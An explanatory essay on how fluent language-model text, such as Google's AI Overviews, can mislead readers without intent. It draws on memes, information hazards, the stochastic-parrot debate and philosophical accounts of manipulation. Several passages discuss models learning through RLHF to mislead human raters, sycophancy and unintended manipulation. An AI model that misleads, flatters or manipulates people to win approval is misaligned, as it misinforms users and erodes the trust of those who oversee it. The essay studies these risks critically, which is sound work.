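# Language models as memetic or cultural hazards: how fluent text can persuade without intent

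## The argument and the terms it uses

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to write and converse. Language models generate the replies of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the summaries that Google shows above its search results. Some writers consider this text a hazard to people's beliefs and to the ideas a culture shares, even when nobody uses it to deceive. Readers who cannot check a statement rely on credibility cues, which are features of the message or its source (fluency, confidence, the apparent absence of a motive) that help them decide whether to believe it. A model supplies these cues about as readily with false statements as with true ones.

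Suppose someone asks Google when Bob Marley's home became a museum, and the summary at the top of the page says 1987. The right year is 1986, according to Supercar Blondie's *Google responds to study suggesting millions of its AI Overviews are actually factually wrong*, which retells a New York Times report from April 2026. The rest of the summary may be sound. The person sees no reason to doubt a tidy sentence about a museum, so they tell a friend and perhaps put the date in an essay, and the error spreads even though nobody lied or wanted anyone to get the year wrong.

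For the same report, the start-up Oumi tested how often Google's AI summaries are correct, using 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, a standard set of factual questions. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that 85% were correct in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model. At Google's volume, the remaining errors still amount to millions of wrong answers an hour. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026) adds that more than half of the correct summaries linked to websites that did not fully support them, so readers cannot always verify a summary by following its links. Google objected that the test questions do not resemble real searches, and it does display a note advising users to double-check. The Decoder also notes that Oumi did not compare the summaries with ordinary search results,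 so the figures cannot show whether readers are worse off than before.

### How a model writes, and what preference training adds

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Its developers trained it by running it over a huge body of human writing and repeatedly adjusting it to predict the next token better. When the text so far reads "The house became a museum in", the years 1986 and 1987 may both get a fair share of the probability. If the right year is 1986 and the program picks 1987, the sentence reads just as smoothly. A person who was unsure might well have hesitated. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, observes that nothing in the computation corresponds to the doubt that makes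 people hesitate.

Preference training is further training that makes a model produce more of the answers that people, or a program imitating them, rate highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes it in three steps. First, people rate a collection of answers. Developers then train a second program, the reward model, to imitate those ratings, because asking people about every answer would cost too much. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher with the reward model. The raters often have little time, and they sometimes approve an answer because it is assertive, long or agreeable. The training pushes the model towards answers that look right to the raters, which are mostly, but not always, the answers that are right.

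### Memes, information hazards and memetic hazards

Dawkins (1976), in "Memes", a chapter of *The Selfish Gene*, coined the word "meme" for a unit of cultural transmission, shortening the Greek-derived "mimeme". A meme is an idea, phrase or practice that spreads as people or programs copy it from one mind or text to another. Dawkins's examples include tunes, catch-phrases, clothes fashions and ways of making pots. A meme does well if its copies are long-lasting, numerous and accurate, and Dawkins thought the number of copies mattered far more than how long any one copy lasted. A meme can do well without being true, though truth can help. A scientific idea, for example, spreads only as far as scientists find it acceptable. Dawkins sometimes wrote as if memes had purposes, but warned that this was only a metaphor. Critics have called much of the later theorising about memes either common sense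 or speculation, but the argument about language models relies only on the idea that memes spread by copying.

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from the actual or potential spread of true information, which may do damage itself or help somebody else to do it. Bostrom deliberately leaves out harm from false information, remarking that many of its forms are obvious. The definition does not require anyone to intend harm. One subtype, the ideological hazard, is an idea that combines with other ideas people already hold and does damage "even in the absence of any intention to harm". Another, the evocation hazard, lies in how information is presented. A vivid description can set off mental processes that a dry one would not.

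In 2020 the research group Convergence Analysis dropped the restriction to true information and proposed the term "memetic downside risks" for the unintended harms that arise when ideas change as they spread. The group expected ideas to drift towards versions that are simpler, more striking, more useful or only seemingly more useful. Its main example is the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which had suggested that a minority of people should take well-paid jobs to give more away. A simplified version of the idea spread so widely that many people came to think the organisation recommended little else, and some of them lost interest in the organisation.

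A memetic or cultural hazard is broader still: a risk of harm from what a text does to beliefs and from its spread, whatever anyone intended. The idea may be true or false, and it need not change on the way. (In science fiction and some online writing the phrase means something narrower, an idea that harms whoever learns it.)

The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is one of Bostrom's examples of an information hazard. It is dangerous because it is correct. As Convergence Analysis notes, one capable reader is enough to cause harm, even if that reader never passes the sequence on. The sequence is a poor example of a memetic hazard because it misleads nobody and can do harm without spreading.

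People can retell the results of a small exploratory trial without its caveats until the claim becomes that the treatment definitely cures cancer. The trial did not establish that, and if the claim is false, it falls outside Bostrom's definition. It is certainly a meme, because it is easier to remember than the original finding and sounds more useful. It is also a memetic hazard, and it could cause harm even if language models did not exist.

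The Marley date, 1987, is false, so it is not an information hazard. It is also hardly a meme when the model first produces it, because nothing about the year is catchy. It still counts as a memetic hazard, because it changes what the reader believes and can spread without being appealing. The reader may repeat it, and the model may give the same year to the next person who asks.

It seems better to keep the two terms separate, although the wrong date could be made to fit Bostrom's definition. Bostrom imagines a believer whose scripture commands the drinking of sea water, and he treats the fact that the scripture contains this command as harmful *true* information. In the same way, it is true that Google's summary gave 1987. But on that reading, any falsehood would count as true information about what somebody wrote, so limiting the definition to true information would exclude nothing.

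### Five premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Readers judge what they cannot check by cues.
2. In people these cues are costly to produce, and so they are informative. In models they are cheap and track truth poorly.
3. Training can favour convincing text without anyone aiming at deception.
4. So people believe model text more than it deserves, and perhaps more than equivalent human text.
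5. Scale and copying turn individual errors into cultural ones.

This five-step form is a reconstruction. The nearest published version is Maynard's, which starts from epistemic vigilance, the mental checks by which people look for reasons to doubt what others tell them. These checks can miss what Maynard calls an "honest non-signal", a real feature of a model, such as fluency, that lacks the information it would carry in a person. The model's fluency and helpfulness are real, so a check for pretence finds nothing. Maynard's four proposed mechanisms all concern one reader and one program, whereas premise 5 above is about a population. Maynard also thinks even a perfectly accurate model could do harm, because its users might stop evaluating what they read, while the five premises are about errors. Maynard calls the whole framework "hypothesis-generating", which seems right for the reconstruction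 too.

Some direct evidence supports the first two premises. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people in the United States exam and trivia questions along with a model's explanation of its answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all old by now) were right on 50 to 63% of the questions, and readers overestimated this figure. The choice of questions may explain some of the overestimate, because the researchers spread them evenly across the models' confidence levels. The models probably did worse on this selection than on an ordinary mix, so a reader judging from experience would have guessed too high anyway. The choice of questions doesn't explain another result, that longer explanations made readers more confident even when the extra length didn't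 improve accuracy.

Steyvers and colleagues also measured the probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers, which users normally don't see. When the researchers had the explanations open with words of doubt or certainty that matched those probabilities, readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The probabilities therefore contained usable information about reliability that the default explanations did not convey.

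Studies conflict on whether a model's stated confidence indicates that its answer is correct. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports that models give high confidence scores that separate right answers from wrong ones poorly, and that the scores depend on which answer the model has committed to and hardly at all on whether that answer is true. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on guessing authors' ages. The correlation between stated confidence and correctness was 0.12 for Claude Fable 5 and negative for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and the older GPT-4o, so those three tended to report more confidence when they were wrong. The task is unusual, so these results are limited evidence about stated confidence in general. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) found stated confidence informative in both models it covered,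 although rewording a prompt without changing its meaning moved the scores enough to alter decisions based on them. Together, these findings support the claim that stated confidence tracks truth poorly, but not the stronger claim that it doesn't track truth at all.

Premise 3 has good theoretical support but shaky experimental support. Wen and colleagues had people judge a model's answers to questions about long passages, before and after preference training. In one version of the experiment, people accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers before the training and 70.2% after it, while the model hardly improved at the task. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code. In ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the program had cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable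 from the remaining text. The reward model had no access to the passages, so the model being trained could learn only to sound right. When they supplied the full passages and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. However, they reran only one of the original set-ups, without the human judges, and they still accept that training on approval creates an incentive to mislead.

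Two other papers narrow premise 3 further. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives mathematically which kind of bias in human ratings leads a reward model to favour sycophancy, or agreement with the user, over correctness. Whether real ratings have this bias has to be checked against data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of ratings and found that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average. There were many ties, and the widest margins were often in cases where agreeing was appropriate. Premise 3 should therefore keep the word "can".

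Premise 4 contains two claims: that readers believe model answers more often than those answers are right, and that they believe them more often than human answers. Either can be true without the other. In an invented example, model answers are right 60% of the time and readers believe 75% of them, so readers overbelieve the model. But if they believe 80% of equally accurate human answers, the model is less persuasive than people. If model answers were instead right 95% of the time and believed 90% of the time, readers would not overbelieve them, even if they believed human answers less often. The readers in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues saw no human explanations, so its results bear only on the first claim. That claim is enough for the argument, because a source that people trust a little too much, as they do many human sources, can still mislead many of them if it answers enough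 questions.

Premise 5 applies here, and volume is only part of it. If a thousand people guessed independently about the Marley museum, their mistakes would vary and the disagreement would show. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* found that a single model's independently generated answers often repeat the same error. Someone who asks twice, or compares answers with a friend who asked the same model, may take the repetition for confirmation. Models can also copy from earlier models. Matthew Kirschenbaum, a professor of English, warned in *Prepare for the Textpocalypse* (2023) that synthetic text posted online would end up in the training data of later models. This was a forecast, but Kirschenbaum could already point to the technology site CNET, which had published dozens of AI-assisted stories to attract traffic. At one point, more than half of them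 turned out to contain errors.

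## Parrots, books and other carriers of meaning

A carrier of meaning is anything that delivers words people can understand, whether or not it understands them. Books, parrots, photocopiers and language models are all carriers. Writers usually explain language models by comparing them with an older carrier, and each comparison suggests how worried readers should be. Comparing a model with a book suggests more danger than comparing it with a parrot, because governments have banned and burned books but hardly anyone is afraid of parrots.

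### Writing that cannot answer

One of the oldest complaints of this kind is about writing itself. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, from the fourth century BC, Socrates tells of an Egyptian god, Theuth, who presents writing to King Thamus as an aid to memory and wisdom. The king replies that people who rely on writing will stop using their memories, and that they will read a great deal without a teacher and so seem wise without being wise. Socrates then compares written words to painted figures, which look alive but stay silent when someone questions them. Written words seem intelligent too, but a reader who asks what they mean only gets the same words again. They also reach everybody, including unsuitable readers, and only their author can defend them when someone attacks them.

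Plato held that people who know something can explain and defend it under questioning. The danger he saw is that students may mistake having read about something for knowing it, and his remedy is a teacher they can question.

The comparison with a book fails because a model can answer questions. Someone who doubts that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987 can ask the chatbot for details. However, the model produces its explanation the same way it produced the date, by predicting likely words, so a good explanation is weaker evidence of knowledge than it would be from a teacher. Asking is still useful, because a second question sometimes exposes a contradiction or prompts a correction. But the readers studied by Steyvers and colleagues trusted longer explanations more even when the extra length added no accuracy. People who question a chatbot may therefore come away more reassured than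 they should be, a risk they don't face with a book because it can't answer them.

### Marks without an author

Two American literary critics, Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels, imagined a text with no author. In "Against Theory" (1982), someone walking on a beach finds a stanza of a Wordsworth poem in the sand. A wave washes up and leaves the next stanza as it recedes. The walker can conclude that some spirit of the sea is writing poetry, or that the waves made the marks by an enormous coincidence. If it was coincidence, Knapp and Michaels hold, the marks only look like words. They were arguing against other critics, who debated how a text's meaning relates to its author's intention. *Intention, Interpretation, and the Balance of Theory* explains that Knapp and Michaels considered meaning and intention identical, so there was no relation to debate.

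Hobbs (1988), in *Against Confusion*, replied from the field of artificial intelligence. He had the opposite intuition about the beach, but thought the example too far-fetched for either intuition to count for much, and that more ordinary cases would be a better test. The *New York Times* once printed that the Pioneer 10 spacecraft carried "a plague" designed to show where its journey began. The writer had meant "plaque". The misprint is funny only because it means something, though nobody intended that meaning. Similarly, a pocket calculator displays 169.88 when someone types in 1129.35 − 959.47. Neither the user nor the manufacturer had that number in mind, yet the user can copy it onto a tax return and become legally responsible for it.

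Hobbs contrasts the calculator with a program that strings English words together at random. If the program printed "Ronald Reagan is a communist", nobody would come to believe that he was one. Neither display has an author, but people act on the calculator's because calculators are reliable. A source's reliability, both actual and apparent, matters to the reader and seems more useful for judging danger than the dispute about meaning.

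Language models have nevertheless revived the dispute. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that what a word means on a given occasion depends partly on the speaker's intentions, and that models have no intentions of the right kind. Suppose a chatbot, asked about flying mammals, replies that a bat is a mammal and can fly. On their view, "bat" refers neither to the animal nor to the sports equipment. The reader chooses the animal because only that reading makes the reply relevant and true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this "ersatz" meaning, which readers supply by treating the words as if a competent speaker had written them. They do not think readers should stop doing this, since people often learn something true this way.

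If that account is right, readers make sense of the reply by assuming a rational and cooperative source, which leaves them exposed to some errors. The assumption helps them work out which kind of bat is meant, but it doesn't help them notice that the museum date is wrong, because "1987" has only one plausible reading and that reading fits the question perfectly.

The wave is also a poor model of a chatbot because the walker sees something astonishing once and has every reason to wonder about it. A chatbot produces readable text every time, so its users have little reason to wonder about it.

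### The octopus and the parrot

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a carrier that learns in their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU*. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands or anything on them, but it is good at statistics and in time learns to predict how B will respond to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

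The octopus handles small talk well. When A describes a newly invented coconut catapult, the octopus can reply with the sort of praise B used to send in similar conversations. A takes this as a judgement on the catapult, although the octopus does not know what a coconut is. Then a bear attacks, and when A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot help.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate by them. They argue that a learner cannot get to that relation from the form of language alone. Their story also shows that A cannot discover the problem while the conversation stays on familiar topics, and discovers it too late, when the bear appears.

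The ending no longer describes today's chatbots well. The octopus heard only two people, whereas a model's training text includes a lot about bears, so a current chatbot would probably give A sensible advice. The octopus also deliberately impersonates B, but the argument about unintended harm does not need a deceiver. The exchange about the catapult still works as a comparison, because A mistakes a merely likely reply for an expert opinion.

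*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, compares a language model to a parrot that puts phrases together by chance ("stochastic" means governed by probabilities). In lecture slides, Bender defines such a parrot as a system for "haphazardly stitching together linguistic forms" from its training data without reference to meaning. She adds that people make sense of the resulting text anyway: "Coherence is in the eye of the beholder". Two people in conversation build a shared picture of what they are talking about, and each can adjust to the other. On this view, someone reading a model's text builds that picture alone and may not realise it.

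"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" presents the parrot as dangerous because it does not understand and listeners assume that it does. Bender's slides also put the parrot under the heading of risks. People now often use "stochastic parrot" to dismiss models as unimpressive instead.

This argument and the one about the beach both connect meaning with intention, but the literary scholar Ted Underwood distinguishes them in *The Empirical Triumph of Theory* (2023). Bender and colleagues treat meaning and intention as different things and ask that words be anchored in intention, while Knapp and Michaels deny that the two can be separated. The first position leaves more room for a hazard, because it allows words to have no intention behind them and still look to the reader as if they do.

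The parrot comparison is weak as a description of how models write, because parrots mostly repeat phrases while models produce sentences that nobody has written before. Askitas (2025), in *Notes on a World with Generative AI*, defends the comparison with an analogy from economics. A statistical model that forecasts prices can output a number that never occurred in its data, but the number will lie close to the line fitted to past prices. Askitas argues that a language model's new sentences are new in the same unsurprising way.

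Other writers have objected to the parrot image or replaced it. Kesting, in *Large Language Models*, places it in a long history of claims that animals, colonised people and machines merely imitate correct language. Cybernetic Forests' *On Flocks* suggests "stochastic flocks" instead for systems such as the agents of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

### ELIZA

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations, and people's reactions to it disturbed him. Its most famous script imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched the user's sentence for keywords, changed "my" to "your" and "I" to "you", and put the result into a template. If someone typed "My boyfriend made me come here", ELIZA could reply "Your boyfriend made you come here". If it found no keyword, it used a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or returned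 to something the user had typed earlier. Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can ask about almost anything without seeming ignorant.

Users confided in ELIZA anyway. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum recalls that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. People now call the tendency to read understanding into a program's words the "ELIZA effect".

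The secretary knew that ELIZA was a program, which suggests that telling people they are talking to a machine may not be enough to keep them detached. But this is only one anecdote, and wanting privacy is not quite the same as believing that the program understands. ELIZA was also less dangerous than a modern chatbot in one important way, because it made almost no claims about the world and so could hardly misinform anyone. A modern model can draw people in and give them false information in the same conversation.

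### Books and libraries

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, a group of social scientists and computer scientists, think it is misleading to compare models to talking creatures. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) compares them instead with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all collect and reorganise what many people know. A market price, for instance, compresses a great deal of information about production into one number. On this view, someone who gets help from a chatbot with a job application is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants, and on the workers who rated the model's answers during preference training.

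The chatbot's personality is then a kind of packaging for information. People have long passed on information through invented characters, and Farrell and colleagues call chatbots "the successor to Hercules, Anansi, and Peter Rabbit". A later essay by two of the group, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), adds that users think they are dealing only with a machine, when they are also dealing with the many people whose text it learned from. Users may therefore overlook the people behind the text, which is the reverse of the usual worry that they will see a person where there is only a script, as ELIZA's users did.

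The comparison with print does not make models harmless. Farrell and colleagues think earlier worries about misinformation in print and television were reasonable, and they point out that societies responded with institutions such as editors, peer review and libel law. They expect models to need similar efforts, and to be most accurate on matters that appear often in the training text and least accurate on rare or new ones.

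One of the group, the statistician Cosma Shalizi, compares models with the card catalogues that libraries used before computers. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2025) writes that worrying about models growing into uncontrollable intelligences makes about as much sense as having nightmares about card catalogues going feral. Shalizi does not conclude that models are unambiguously good.

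A language model differs from a library catalogue in how it handles missing information. A visitor who finds no cards on a subject can see that the library has nothing on it. A model, as Shalizi explains, treats unfamiliar questions as similar to familiar ones, a procedure statisticians call smoothing, so it can produce a sensible-looking answer to a question that never occurred in its training text. The answer is often correct, and this is a large part of what makes models useful. But readers may not notice when a model is guessing, because its guess about an obscure museum can look just like its answer about a famous one.

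Print's institutions are also hard to apply to chatbots. An editor reads a book before it comes out, and reviewers can all discuss the same text afterwards, but most chatbot replies have only one reader.

### Libraries or librarians?

If models are like books, it is puzzling that they can produce meaningful sentences no human wrote. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) tries to solve this puzzle. It uses "bibliotechnism" for the view that models are tools for processing human text and have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

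When a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence has meaning because someone with beliefs and intentions produced it. They call this basic meaning. A photocopy of the sentence has derivative meaning, inherited from the original, even if the page fell into a faulty machine by accident and no one wanted a copy.

Next they consider a program that copies single words at random from human text. Each word inherits its meaning, but the string as a whole does not, because nothing from the original text connects the words. If the program happens to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", that is a fluke, like a sentence blown into sand dunes by the wind.

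Then they imagine a program that takes a human sentence and swaps one name for another. It might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The sentence is new and false, but it still has meaning because it keeps the structure of the original.

They argue that language models preserve something more general, which they call intelligibility. Grammar alone would not be enough, since "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but makes no sense. Models produce readable text because they were trained on readable text, and they would very probably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. This dependence lets a new sentence inherit meaning from the sentences in the training text.

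Lederman and Mahowald say explicitly that a sentence can be intelligible without being true. "Shakespeare was born in 2023" passes the test. Their account therefore closely fits premise 2 of the argument: models reliably pick up from human writing what makes a sentence easy to follow, but less reliably what makes it correct.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the comparison with copying. A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* keeps its meaning because the machine barely changes the text. A careless enough handwritten copy would lose what Carson meant, and a model changes the text far more than that. They think Lederman and Mahowald have shown only that people can *read* a meaning into the output, which is ersatz meaning again. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) takes a third position, separating theories of how thoughts get their meaning from theories of how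 words do. A model's words might then count as meaningful even if the model fails the test for having meaningful thoughts.

Lederman and Mahowald also raise a problem for bibliotechnism. They asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give true facts under the new name. It described "Marion Starlight", who criticised the French monarchy, served on the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name clearly refers to Robespierre, but presumably no text in the training data uses it for him, so it cannot have inherited its reference from that data.

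Perhaps the human intention comes from somewhere else. Lederman and Mahowald consider the people who rate answers in preference training, the model's creators, the user who writes the prompt and the reader of the reply, and they find a difficulty with each. If the name's reference depended on the user's intention, for instance, the name should refer to nobody when a random process happens to generate the same prompt, which they find implausible. They think the reader is the most promising candidate, but a theory based on readers has trouble explaining why a sentence means something when a person writes it but nothing when the wind forms it in the sand.

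A simpler explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a theory in the philosophy of mind, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. For anyone who gives this theory some credence, the invented name is some evidence that models have intentions, and so resemble librarians more than libraries. The evidence is modest, since many philosophers reject interpretationism. Lederman and Mahowald also stress that rabbits and spiders have beliefs and desires.

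Readers can't find an invented name in any library. Lederman and Mahowald asked for one, so it misled nobody. But Askitas points out that a model can also generate text that only reads like a citation, in effect predicting what a citation would look like. Someone who searches for the nonexistent work will find nothing, and may doubt the search rather than the citation.

### The comparisons side by side

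Plato's complaints about writing make a fairly good checklist for the other carriers.

| Carrier | Replies? | Adapts to the reader? | Accountable author? | Same for everyone? | New sentences? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed book | No | No | Author and publisher | Yes | No |
| Poem left by waves | No | No | None | Yes | Only by chance |
| Parrot | With stock phrases | Hardly | None, at most an owner | Largely | Rarely |
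| ELIZA | Yes | Reuses the user's words | Weizenbaum, for the script | No | By filling in templates |
| Card catalogue | Points to books | No | Cataloguers | Yes | No |
| Language model | Yes | Yes | Disputed | No | Yes |
| Person in conversation | Yes | Yes | The speaker | No | Yes |

The language model and the person differ only in whether someone is accountable for the text. Srivastava (2025), in *Large Language Models Threaten Language's Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, argues that readers have always been able to assume that a text came from a person they could criticise or take to court. With model text, responsibility may lie with whoever wrote the prompt, trained the model or supplied the data. A reader who relies on conversational habits will therefore understand most of what a model does but misjudge who is responsible for it.

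The table leaves out scale. A book can reach millions of readers, but they all read the same words, so one reader who spots a mistake can warn the rest. A person adapts to the listener but can talk to only a limited number of people. A popular chatbot adapts to each user and reaches as many people as any book. Its developer can improve the model, as Google did with the one behind its search summaries, but this does not correct the replies people have already read.

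### Harm without understanding

Parrots and books can do harm, so even if language models are only parrots or only books, as people sometimes argue, it doesn't follow that fears about the models' influence are silly.

Suppose a parrot has learned to say "The gate's shut" from its owner. A visitor calls from the kitchen to ask about the gate, the parrot answers, and the dog runs through the open gate into the road. The parrot knew nothing about gates, and the accident required only a listener who took its words for a person's report. Or suppose a printer swaps two captions in a guide to wild mushrooms. Some readers will eat the wrong one, even though everyone knows that books don't understand mushrooms, because they trust the book as a record of what somebody knew. A chatbot can mislead in both ways, since it talks like a person and people consult it like a reference book.

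In 2017 the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* reported that police had arrested a Palestinian construction worker over a Facebook post. He had written "good morning" in Arabic, and Facebook's translation software, which neither understood the post nor intended any harm, had turned this into "attack them" in Hebrew. No officer who could read Arabic checked the original before the arrest, and the police released him after some hours.

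If language models understand nothing, they cannot lie in the ordinary sense, because lying requires beliefs and intentions. Whether manipulation also requires intent is a separate question. But models without understanding would also lack a safeguard against mistakes. A pharmacist reading out a dose ten times too high might notice that it would kill the patient, but such a model could not notice this any more than a loudspeaker could. If models do understand something of what they write, they may catch more of their own mistakes but also become better at deceiving people.

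### Models that prove theorems

Language models now prove new theorems. This is hard to reconcile with Askitas's 2025 claim that models can recombine what they have seen but cannot invent, because an idea that nobody has expressed leaves no trace in the training text. A similar result was already public when Askitas wrote. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose programs and automatic tests pick out the best ones. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices (square grids) of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method the mathematician Volker Strassen published in 1969.

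A parrot cannot repeat a proof that nobody has given. If an improvement on Strassen's method still counts as near the fitted line, as Askitas might argue, it is hard to see what would count as far from it, and the analogy is no longer useful for identifying what models cannot do.

Changes in training also weaken the comparison with a parrot. In *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, the blogger segyges notes that developers now train models on the results of running code and on whether a proof-checking program accepts their proofs. Training makes the accepted kind of proof more likely. These results give the model information beyond the form of text. Bender and Koller had accepted that such signals could provide partial grounding, and segyges concludes that, by their standard, current models have some access to meaning, at least for programming languages such as Java.

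None of this settles how far readers should trust a model on other subjects. A proof checker rejects an invalid proof, however well written. Someone who asks a model when a museum opened usually has no such checker, only the model's answer and perhaps a link that may not support it. News that models prove new theorems could even make that person more willing to believe the date it gives.

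## How text can exploit readers when nobody intends it

People usually persuade each other on purpose, and some definitions require intent, which makes "persuasion without intent" a contradiction. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, adopts Daniel O'Keefe's definition of persuasion as "a successful intentional effort at influencing another's mental state through communication", made while the other person has some freedom. McKenna explains that a speaker whose remark unintentionally changes a listener's attitude has not persuaded the listener. Manipulation sounds even more deliberate than persuasion.

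This objection is mostly about how to define persuasion. *Artificial Influence* (2023) defines AI persuasion as any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intends it. One of its examples is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer. In 2022, Google asked him to check whether its language model LaMDA used discriminatory language. While talking to LaMDA, Lemoine became convinced that it was sentient. Google had not wanted this, and his supervisor dismissed the idea and put him on leave. O'Keefe's definition excludes this case because nobody intended to change Lemoine's beliefs.

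A more serious doubt is whether text can "exploit" readers when nobody intends it to. Unplanned mistakes ought to be scattered at random, like misprints, and should match readers' weaknesses only by luck. If text matches those weaknesses well, something must explain the match.

### Selection without a planner

The early spider orchid offers bees no nectar. Its flower smells very much like a female mining bee, and part of it roughly resembles her body. A male tries to mate with the flower, leaves with pollen stuck to him and carries it to the next orchid he tries to mate with. The flower came to fit the male's habits closely without any planning, because in each generation the plants that happened to smell slightly more like the female attracted more males and left more seeds.

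The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this "competence without comprehension". In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he argued that natural selection and computers both achieve it. The orchid smells like a bee for a reason, but neither the plant nor anyone else ever had that reason in mind. Dennett called such reasons "free-floating rationales".

Preference training works in a similar way. The model produces varied answers, raters favour some, and training makes answers like those more common. If raters are too easily swayed by confident prose, training will make the answers more confident, even if everyone involved wanted only good answers.

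But most flowers that bees pollinate reward them with nectar, and selection by bees helped produce those flowers too. So the comparison shows that exploitation can arise without a planner, but not how often it does. It also fails in one respect, because developers choose the raters and can inspect the output.

### Accounts of manipulation

Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation has to be intentional. On an influential account by Robert Noggle, which Michael Klenk discusses in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025), a manipulator intends to trick people into a belief, desire or emotion that violates some norm. A scammer who poses as a relative to ask for money fits this description, but a chatbot does only if it has intentions or if somebody is using it to carry out theirs.

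*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four elements used in definitions of manipulation and finds difficulties with each.

- **Incentives.** A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises its reward during training. It may never act on the incentive, for example because the training was too short. In principle, an untrained system could also behave manipulatively by chance, with no incentive at all.
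- **Intent.** A system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. This separates a systematic pattern from an accident, but researchers do not agree on how to test for it.
- **Covertness.** This is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Few people understand these systems, so a great deal of their influence may count as covert. Asking people whether a system changed them can also prompt them to say yes.
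- **Harm.** One proposal counts an action as harmful if the person would have been better off without it. But that requires an estimate of how the person would have changed anyway, and some changes, such as learning something from the news, are good.

A flattering chatbot could have an incentive to influence users, do so covertly and harm them without planning anything. Whether this counts as manipulation depends on whether the definition requires intent. Carroll and colleagues leave that question open, but they conclude that without an agreed definition and reliable measurements, nobody can rule out that systems learn to manipulate people against the designers' wishes. They also insist that designers remain responsible for safety.

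Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* defines a manipulator as someone who aims for another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregards whether that method reveals any reasons the person may have for doing so. In one example, a father who wants his daughter to cancel a trip to New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. He hides nothing, and she may see what he is doing. On this account he still manipulates her, because he chose guilt for its effect, without caring whether it showed her any reasons to cancel. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes this disregard as negligence.

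That definition still requires an aim. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024), Klenk replaced the manipulator's aim with the *function* of the influence. A website that makes a subscription hard to cancel has the function of locking customers in, even if no individual designer intended it. Klenk also renamed the fault from "carelessness" to "indifference", because many manipulators plot very carefully.

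Some software shows visitors two versions of a web page and automatically keeps the one that sells more. A website owner who switches it on may want only higher sales, yet end up with a page that tricks people. This is hard to call manipulation on Noggle's account, since the owner did not intend to trick anyone. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* counts it as manipulation because the owner was indifferent to how the page achieved its effect.

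A definition of manipulation that merely drops the requirement of intent counts too many cases as manipulation. In *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, Pepp, Sterken and colleagues describe a case in which one person triggers a sudden desire in another, Daniel, to get drunk and relive a former relationship. The desire bypasses Daniel's rational decision-making, but the other person has not manipulated him. Pepp, Sterken and colleagues still think an account without intent can work if it handles such cases. Klenk's appeal to functions is one way to handle them, because making Daniel drink was not the function of anything the other person did.

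The indifference account gives a mixed result for language models. The wrong year for the Marley museum is a failed prediction, and nothing suggests it was there to influence the reader. The assured tone is a better candidate for manipulation, if the model writes that way because raters approved of it. But raters presumably approve of politeness too, and it would be odd to call every polite chatbot manipulative. Klenk admits that avoiding an overly broad verdict on generative AI remains a key challenge.

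### "Objective" or "effect" in EU law

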